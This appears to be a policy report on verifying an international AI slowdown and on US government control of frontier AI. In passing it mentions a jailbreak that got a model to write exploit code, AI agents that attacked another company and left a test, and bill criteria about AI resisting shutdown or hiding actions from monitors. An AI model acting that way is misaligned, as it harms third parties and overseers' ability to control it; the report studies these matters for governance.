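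Their methods are for jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need methods that can detect smaller jobs. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At that rate, one chip would take about 700,000 hours to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would reach it in three days, and 80 chips in a year. Five thousand chips running for three months could perform 15 times as many operations as the ceiling allows, so a system that catches every job of that size could still miss a smaller one well over the ceiling.

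Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a government that spends billions of dollars on AI, might spend billions more on defeating inspectors, and has the chips in its own buildings. Such a government would accept drawbacks that no company would, such as training 20 per cent more slowly to make the work look like ordinary use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification and enforcement to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take more than eight years.

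### One data centre, from registration to a finding

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s in a country that has agreed to the 10²⁴ ceiling. The operator registers each chip's serial number, owner and location, and updates the entry when a chip changes hands. Inspectors compare the register with the records of the factory and of every firm that handled the chips afterwards.

They then visit and check a random sample of serial numbers. If 500 of the 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 80 are missing, which is enough to break the ceiling within a year, the inspectors need to check about 370 for the same chance. Cameras and guards at the exits show whether chips leave between visits.

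The operator also reports what the chips have been doing, in enough detail for the inspectors to repeat it. They pick short stretches of a reported training run and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the reported run probably took place, although a skilled cheat might be able to fake the records. Even then, the chips could also have done work that the operator did not report.

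To check for a forbidden run, the inspectors count chip-hours. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the reported jobs explain 6 million and power readings suggest that the chips were idle for another million. That leaves 200,000 unexplained, too few for a forbidden run. But a 10 per cent error in the readings would be 720,000 chip-hours, enough to hide a forbidden run. If the cheat could spread the run over a year, even a 1 per cent error would be too large. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to be imprecise, so these sensors would not be enough to enforce a ceiling this low.

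Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler approach of stopping the chips from working together. The operator would divide them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could answer users' text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. Under the draft treaty, the groups would have to be smaller, since 128 H100s alone could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

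If everything fits, the inspectors report that the site complies. If something doesn't, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps: asking for an explanation, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, having some chips stopped temporarily and imposing partial penalties. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation. Each step takes time, and by Gan's reasoning a finding is of little use once a secret programme has passed the point where the leader paused. Governments would also have to act on the finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, mainly refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council and cannot punish anyone itself.

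### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. They hope each could eventually support all four checks on its own, so that the checks would still work if one source failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | The most complete view of the work | Somebody may have tampered with the chips or their design |
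| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat some reported work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, with technical problems still to solve |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Almost ready to use | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
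| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no consent from the inspected state | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The layers help because cheating on one often exposes the cheat to another. A government could try to corrupt the records that chips keep, but a network tap or power meter does not depend on those records. Secretly changing a chip's design would normally involve many people at the manufacturer, any of whom might talk. A small, loyal team is less likely to talk, but it cannot easily make a data centre use less electricity. Building a data centre underwater would hide it from satellites, but the builder might have to hire one of the few companies that know how.

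However, the six layers partly depend on one another. Someone has to find a data centre before fitting taps or sensors to it, and interviews and whistleblower programmes work best when the government lets inspectors meet staff. If an agreement exempts a site from inspection, national intelligence is the only layer sure to remain.

### What exists and what still needs research

Most of the estimates below are from Scher and Thiergart. The entry on whistleblowers and interviews is from Baker and colleagues, and the one on metering is from Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which takes the times from earlier work.

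| Method | What it would establish | Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Where declared chips are | Possible now | Under a year |
| Cameras and guarded gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Used in arms control | Under two years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Anything the staff know | Used in other fields | Little preparation |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips cannot join a large run | Existing technology with small changes | No figure |
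| Timing signals to and from a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Needs better-protected chips | Two to four years |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Where the chip is and what it runs | Early development | One to two years, plus about a year to produce and fit |
| Repeating reported work | That a reported run took place | Needs trusted computers and research on faked records | No figure |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations it has done | Needs research | 18 months to four years, plus about four more to spread |

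Ansari rates 20 hardware methods for checking compliance and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. If serious work on metering began at the end of 2026, metering would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project expects fully automated coding before then, so an agreement made in time to slow it would probably have to begin with people counting chips.

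The estimates in the table count from the start of a serious effort, which has hardly begun. Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated metering by a secure processor as needing research. Funders gave $4.1 million for work on such processors in 2024 and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025, far less than the billions that a cheating government might spend.

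Researchers have made some technical progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all traffic in and out of a data centre, along with the time it passed. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its reported jobs match the recorded traffic. The method does not look for undeclared chips. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* describes a draft scheme by Cankaya that would let countries that do not trust each other at all check each other's data centres, though many parts of it still need a lot more work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how to check limits on research as well.

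Experts disagree about how long a government would have to wait before it could verify compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that rules for data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that no new technology is needed, because inspectors could work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment. That seems right for large declared sites, which have many employees and a lot of equipment, but inspections would help much less with sites that inspectors do not know about or may not enter.

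Governments have prepared very little. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin write that binding, verifiable agreements between the United States and China are a long way off. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main US federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI, and China has no single specialised equivalent. EconoTimes reported on 17 November 2026 that the US and Chinese governments had not said who would staff their planned channel for incident warnings or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). In their IFP recommendations, Fist and colleagues urge Washington to use its talks with Beijing to prepare for verification.

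### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can watch each chip in a monitored building however low the limit is, and can turn off the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also remains feasible for now because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the required lithography machines.

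The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch used public sources, and a government with legal powers and spies would trace many more chips. Still, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, and 80 of them could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in a year.

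Satellites would not find a group that small. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. Eighty H100s would use under a hundredth of that and fit in an ordinary building. Satellites could help enforce only a much higher ceiling, which would also let declared developers build more capable models.

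If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. Old chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones. A country that wanted a verifiable slowdown in 2030 would therefore benefit from registering chips now, even without any agreement on how they may be used.

### What an exempt site does to the chip account

Inspectors can look for hidden chips by starting with the number that manufacturers delivered to a country, then subtracting those they have counted at inspected sites and those they have seen destroyed. Any remaining chips are unaccounted for. The numbers below are invented.

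| | No exemption | Exempt base, no figure declared | Exempt base, total declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the country | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Counted at inspected sites | 930,000 | 780,000 | 780,000 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Declared at the military base | none | not known | 150,000 |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | 170,000 | 20,000, if the declaration is true |

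Without an exemption, the 20,000 unexplained chips are a reason to investigate. If the number of chips at the base is undeclared, the government can say all 170,000 are there. Inspectors cannot tell whether some are instead in a secret laboratory, and they have no clear grounds for asking.

A declared total limits how many chips a state can say are at the exempt base, but the declaration could be false. If a state declares 150,000 chips and the base has only 100,000, the other 50,000 could be somewhere else and the totals would still add up. But a specific number gives other states something to disprove, and a defector or an intercepted delivery record might help them do so. Negotiators could also write a maximum into the agreement to stop the exemption from growing each year.

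Sealing the base would help more. After one supervised count of the chips already inside, inspectors would stay outside and count chips at the gate. Broken chips would have to come out through the same gate for destruction. Inspectors could also measure the base's electricity use. Each H100 needs about a kilowatt, so 150,000 need about 150 megawatts, and a base that never used more than 100 megawatts could not be running them all. Some chips might be spares, but the government would have to explain why it had them.

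These measures restore the chip count but do nothing about how the chips are used. With 150,000 H100s, the base could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. Giving inspectors limited access could narrow this gap. They might see only the cables, with everything else covered, and confirm that the chips were in small, poorly connected groups. The armed forces could then run existing models but would find it hard to train large new ones. This would make a military exemption much less valuable, so a government that wanted the exemption for training would refuse.

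A state that does not sign is even harder to check, because it has no duty to declare anything. The account can show how many chips members sent there, and export controls can reduce that number, but the account does not include chips made there. Such a state could also rent computing power from a member without importing any chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

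### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promised not to develop or keep biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful or protective purpose. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's original members, had a veto.

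At about the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. It did some of that work, but it also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate, military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but only learned how large the programme was in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

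British and American experts visited some sites of Biopreparat, the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, in 1991, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year. But talks about visits to Russia's military biological laboratories later failed, and those laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

Relying on staff to disclose violations is one of the few verification methods ready for use on AI today, but the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat suggests it may fail. Despite the program's huge workforce, the secret largely held for about 15 years. An AI project needs far fewer people. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and automation could reduce the number needed. However, the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to interview Soviet scientists and gave the scientists no safe way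 to report violations. An AI agreement could provide both.

Chips also make AI easier to check than biology. Biologists can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that breweries and vaccine factories also need, but a country that cannot make advanced chips such as the H100 has to get them from somebody who can. A large data centre also needs a lot of electricity. In AI, as in biology, the same equipment does permitted and forbidden work, so a visitor who saw only the building would learn little.

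The Biological Weapons Convention had no general military exemption, so the Soviet Union had to hide Biopreparat's weapons work. Under an AI agreement that exempted military work, a company with a defence contract could do otherwise prohibited work openly. Inspectors would have to decide which of its chips were being used for that work, and both the company and the defence ministry would benefit if more chips were counted as exempt. An exemption for a named base with a fixed number of chips would be much easier to check than one for any work with a military purpose.

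### Protecting secrets

Companies and governments have good reasons to fear inspection, because model weights and training methods are valuable and easy to copy, and an inspector might also work for a rival's intelligence service. Lawfare suggests cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. The United States could then show China that a model met a rule without giving it the model.

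Baker and colleagues describe a more physical version, in which inspectors would supply and guard a small group of computers while the inspected country controlled everything that left the room. The computers would take in the weights and code and output only a short answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". AISI has already tried running confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into some chips.

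A determined government may be able to defeat those features. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Inspectors can read the traffic from network taps only if the operator leaves it unencrypted or shares the key.

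The methods that are ready now expose the most information. An inspector who sits beside researchers and questions them will learn things that have nothing to do with compliance. A government that wants an agreement soon has to accept some leaks, because hardware that would better protect its secrets may be years away. Even the number and location of the chips at a military base may be sensitive, but this objection is weaker than it sounds, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

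### Who gains power from verification

Inspectors gain power whenever the evidence is unclear. They have to decide whether 20,000 unexplained chips are a clerical error or a secret project, and whether to demand that a company stop its machines in the meantime. They would gain much more power if chips worked only with a current licence, because whoever issued the licences could shut down a data centre by not renewing them.

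Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a system in which the inspected country issues its own licences while inspectors watch, so the inspectors would know which chips were running but could not stop them. This protects countries from abuse, but a country that decided to break the agreement could keep licensing its own chips.

The states that control chip supply would gain too, because the account starts from their companies' figures. TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers are in the United States or countries friendly to it. China would have to trust these companies' records and let inspectors into its own chip factories. Scher and Thiergart want AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to agree. They point out that other countries could still use the chips through the cloud, but a country that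 rents its computing power from abroad can lose access in a dispute with the host.

Exemptions would mainly strengthen intelligence agencies, which might be the only ones able to say what was happening at an uninspected base. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This works when the two are open rivals, but the agencies can be wrong or misused. In 2003 the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had found none, and none existed. If the United States and China both had exempt bases, each might also keep quiet about what it knew of the other's, and the remaining members would have no independent way to find out.

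## How control can shift to government inside a participating country

A government with the power to halt a company's AI development needs to know when to use it, so it will want to examine new models before anyone else uses them. Officials can then delay a model's release, set conditions on it or influence who gets it. If their tests and criteria are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they acted on a real danger. If a slowdown exempts the government's own work, the government can also hire researchers and rent chips that companies are no longer allowed to use for frontier development. Officials could have a good reason for each of these steps and still end up with most of the power over frontier AI.

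The United States has no slowdown law, but by November 2026 its government had taken some of these steps for security reasons.

| Step | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government orders a company to withdraw a model | Happened in June 2026 |
| Officials examine new models before release | Happening, with the companies' consent |
| Officials delay a release | Happened in mid-2026, apparently without a formal order |
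| Officials keep the criteria secret | Ordered in June 2026 |
| The state builds its own frontier model | Allowed, and agencies have orders to prepare staff and computing facilities; no public sign of such a model |
| A state project takes over staff and chips that a slowdown has idled | Predicted |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the US government used export-control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for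 everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could write the same code, including the company's less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were exceptionally strong.

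Officials let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work beside government testers, and significant compute for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

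Some of these promises were not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But a company whose best product is off the market is in a weak position to refuse new ones. The suspension was the first time the US government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The center expects more such orders and suggests that officials could also forbid companies from fully automating AI research. If officials did so under existing powers, they would slow AI development in the US without a vote in Congress.

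Export-control law let officials act quickly but imprecisely. It regulates what foreigners may receive, so concern about one jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) led to a recall for Americans too. Anthropic thinks government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that this order fell short of that. The order also covered foreign employees. An access order like this can hold up research inside a company if many of its researchers are foreign, so it would slow some developers more than others.

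### Early access and the NSA

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a gentler way for officials to see such models. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. Its director must consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but none of them has a veto. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology or AI research would not necessarily qualify.

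Under the order, developers can voluntarily let officials preview a covered model for up to 30 days. Officials also help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

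In practice, companies may not feel free to decline. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that after the Fable suspension no sane developer will simply release a frontier model. Officials also stopped Anthropic from expanding its partner programme for cyber defence and told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Leicht writes that the companies complied and never tested whether the government could have forced them to.

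Leicht expects this discretion to grow quietly. An official who dislikes a release can delay it by finishing the tests late, or by calling back on Monday instead of Friday, without forbidding it. Because the leading American companies are so close together, a 30-day delay could erase much of one company's lead. This part of his argument is a prediction, and he gives no example of officials deliberately delaying a test.

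Secrecy would make such a delay hard to detect. The benchmarking process is classified, and officials share results with developers "as appropriate". The framework for early access was due on 1 August, and Leicht reports that the administration refused to publish it. Some secrecy is sensible because a list of what each model can attack would help attackers, and developers could train models on published test questions. But a government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold, the decision and the number of days it took. Without that information, a company cannot show that a rival's similar model was cleared faster.

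### The state's own models, staff and chips

On 5 June Trump also signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They may develop AI themselves where a commercial product would not be secure or suitable enough. Officials had until 3 September to plan for new high-security computing facilities and issue a classified annex, and until 3 October to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

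The memorandum also limits suppliers' control over military AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or substantially alter it without federal approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets this as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Many people saw it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

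These powers would become more important during a slowdown. Suppose Congress made companies wait 60 days, the short end of Amodei's range, before using a new model to help build the next one. If the rule did not apply to government, an agency with early access could use the model for AI research two months before the company that made it could. The terms of early access might forbid this, but outsiders cannot check because the framework is unpublished.

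A slowdown would also free the people and machines that a state project needs. A company held to half speed would have spare chips to rent out and researchers with less to do. The expert reserve and special pay rates in the memorandum would help the government recruit those researchers. A secret project would still have trouble using many of them, because security clearances normally go to citizens and the laboratories employ many foreigners. The memorandum does not order anybody to train a frontier model, and its computing facilities depend on money from Congress.

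### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei wrote in November that it recommends steps similar to hosting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has begun to do.

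Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and linked it to the accord. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The Force must report by 1 February 2027 on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. It will also consider how to handle AI incidents better under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

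The head of the intelligence agencies now coordinates civilian AI policy as well, but that need not make the policy stricter. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high", quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, is an argument against slowing the companies down. The Force is neither a regulator nor a research laboratory, and none of its announced duties lets it stop a model.

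### A bill to order shutdowns

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would put a power to stop AI systems into law. Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large developers would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a serious incident, which the bill defines as one of the following:

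- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and report every order to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

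These conditions are much narrower than the grounds for the Fable suspension. A jailbreak that exposes minor software flaws meets none of them, so the bill would not have authorised that order. But the bill would leave export controls in place, so officials could still use whichever law was easier. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. That attack began in a test of cyber skills, and the definition excludes what happens during structured testing, but the agents went outside the test.

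A government project would almost certainly fall outside the bill as written. The bill applies to organisations that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and an agency that trained a model for its own use would earn nothing from it. The secretary could widen the definition by rule, and would have to consider national-security capabilities when doing so. But extending it to the Pentagon or the NSA would mean regulating other parts of the same administration.

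The bill is also in tension with the June memorandum. It would require companies to keep a working off-switch, but under the memorandum, agencies are not to depend on systems that a company can switch off. A company could perhaps build a switch that needs federal approval to use. It could also give the armed forces a separate copy of the model that the company cannot reach, but a shutdown would leave that copy running.

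### How far it might go

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would gather frontier AI research into a single secret project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Other researchers thought this unlikely, because companies such as Google are enormous and their AI labs are hard to separate from the rest of the business. They expected "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private while the government gradually gains control through contracts, inspections, limits on customers and perhaps approval of large training runs.

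Events in 2026 fit soft nationalization better than Aschenbrenner's prediction. Officials have used export controls, contract terms and early access, but have not taken over any frontier company. They have not put government representatives on company boards or claimed a general right to approve training runs, though some versions of soft nationalization include these measures.

Leicht expects the process to continue because states normally take control of technologies that threaten their monopoly on force. They failed with strong encryption, but that was software anyone could copy, whereas frontier AI needs conspicuous data centres and a lot of capital. Officials also reasonably ask whether someone could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, whether a paying customer could find a jailbreak, and whether a spy could steal the weights from an ordinary data centre. A company can usually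 answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, and Leicht thinks no intelligence official or worried politician will accept that.

Leicht predicts that officials will often overreach and then retreat, but keep some of what they gained each time. The Fable 5 ban, for example, ended after 18 days, but the promises of early access and compute remained. Cloud companies might eventually have to ask the government before hosting a model, developers before releasing one, and multinationals before sending weights abroad. A president could go further with export-control law and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industrial production. Leicht thinks these laws could turn a private laboratory into a semi-official body quite quickly.

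Leicht's boldest claim is that government control could last, because the state could use the best AI to monitor chips and rival developers. This is much more speculative, because small hidden sites are hard to find and Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. The US government could discourage domestic use of these models, as he expects, but it could not stop Chinese developers from improving them.

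*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, describes the worst outcome, in which someone uses AI to seize power. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could fight, plan and administer in their place would remove that obstacle. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and a small group's sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

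Sole access to the strongest models is the danger that a partial slowdown could increase most directly. Congress, the courts, the press and the states have a better chance of detecting and resisting an illegal plan if they can use models about as strong as the president's. An exempt project could get months ahead of the slowed companies, and the public might be even further behind. Nobody has carried out a coup in this way. The report's concerns apply equally to company leaders. Its proposed remedies include giving several institutions access to advanced AI, testing for hidden loyalties, and training models to refuse to help with a coup.

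The June memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for keeping AI use within the law. But it gives suppliers a reason to remove restrictions that officials dislike, because those that keep them could lose their contracts. A supplier could argue that refusing illegal orders is consistent with the memorandum, but the agencies would be the first to decide whether it is.

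### The case for public control

Government control would replace a system in which a few unelected executives make most of the decisions about training and release. A government answers to courts and a legislature, and voters can remove it, whereas people outside a company have far fewer ways to overrule its chief executive.

The risks that officials want to control are also real. OpenAI's models attacked another company without being instructed to, and Leicht thinks careless or hostile developers will eventually have equally capable systems. A company that causes an accident should not be the only body able to order a stop. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office that no law now guarantees that a developer can shut its system down.

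Armed forces also have good reason not to depend on a supplier's goodwill. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Even people who agree with his decision may think a businessman should not have been the one to make it.

These arguments support giving government the power to stop dangerous work more strongly than they support letting it act in secret. Secrecy weakens the claim that government is more accountable than companies, because voters cannot punish officials for decisions they never hear about. Companies also keep secrets, so secrecy alone does not make government the worse choice. An elected administration issued the Fable order, but its officials used a law written for other purposes and gave the company little explanation.

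A government can have the power to stop companies without exempting a project of its own. Supporters of such an exemption would answer that rival armies will not stop, and that a government needs a project in reserve in case an agreement collapses. That argument is serious when rivals are exempt, but it might justify only a project with a fixed number of chips.

### Who would check the government

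Leicht does not expect to stop the state from taking more control. He wants to divide the new powers among Congress, civilian agencies and independent evaluators, so that the intelligence agencies do not hold them all. The possible checks differ considerably in what information they give access to and whether they apply to the state's own work.

| Check | Who appoints it | What it may see | Whom it tells | Does it reach government projects? |
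|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Voters | Agency reports and evidence it demands; only some members see the most secret material | The public, except about secrets | Yes, through budgets, laws and committees |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | Mainly models that companies agree to show | Companies, other agencies and sometimes the public | It has no general right to inspect them |
| Independent evaluators in the FRONTIER Act | Probably government licenses them and developers hire them, as in earlier state proposals | Developers' models and safety measures | Presumably the developer and the government | Aimed at private developers |
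| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and promised at OpenAI | The company, while the scheme is voluntary | Roughly what an employee can see | The company, and others as far as their terms allow | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Presumably the company | Its internal controls | Presumably its board | No |

Legislation is the most important of these because it can define the others. A law can state when officials may intervene, require them to give reasons and allow companies to appeal. Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, such as the FRONTIER Act sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, because he expects any law passed after a disaster to give the president more power. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

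Federal legislation can also concentrate control. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of a different bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. A single national standard is simpler for companies, but states could not set stricter limits if federal officials did too little.

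Civilian agencies are generally easier for Congress and the public to watch than intelligence agencies. Leicht is encouraged that CAISI regained influence after it had seemed close to disappearing. But civilian agencies do not always show more restraint. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, suspended Fable 5. They are not always open either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements that let the department test models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results.

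Independent evaluators could weaken the argument that only the NSA has the expertise to test AI models. Leicht hopes they will become better at it than the agencies before the agencies build up their own staff. They already have some experience. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and METR publicly reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI itself granted that access. Like a financial auditor, an evaluator who depends on a company for access or fees has a reason to avoid offending it, unless a public body can protect the evaluator's appointment.

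Amodei confirmed in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, which puts them further along than the legislation in Congress. The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had promised to match the commitment at OpenAI. The evaluators would be well placed to notice a company breaking its own limits. They would be less useful against a government that received a copy of the model and kept training it on its own machines, because they would lose access to the copy when it left the company.

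The June memorandum calls for standard tests of AI in security agencies, but the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence write the test methods, and White House officials review them. Congress can investigate further through its intelligence committees and can refuse to fund a project, but a president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. A slowdown law could apply the same limits to government laboratories as to companies, or require those laboratories to admit evaluators with security clearances who report to Congress. Without such a rule, Congress would depend mainly on what the agencies told it and on employees willing to contradict them.

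## What say and what way out individuals would keep

An employee who contradicts an agency may lose their job, and how much that matters depends on what other jobs are available. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of this problem. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by objecting, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave often strengthens an objection, because managers who ignore the objection may lose the person. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives their objections more time to work.

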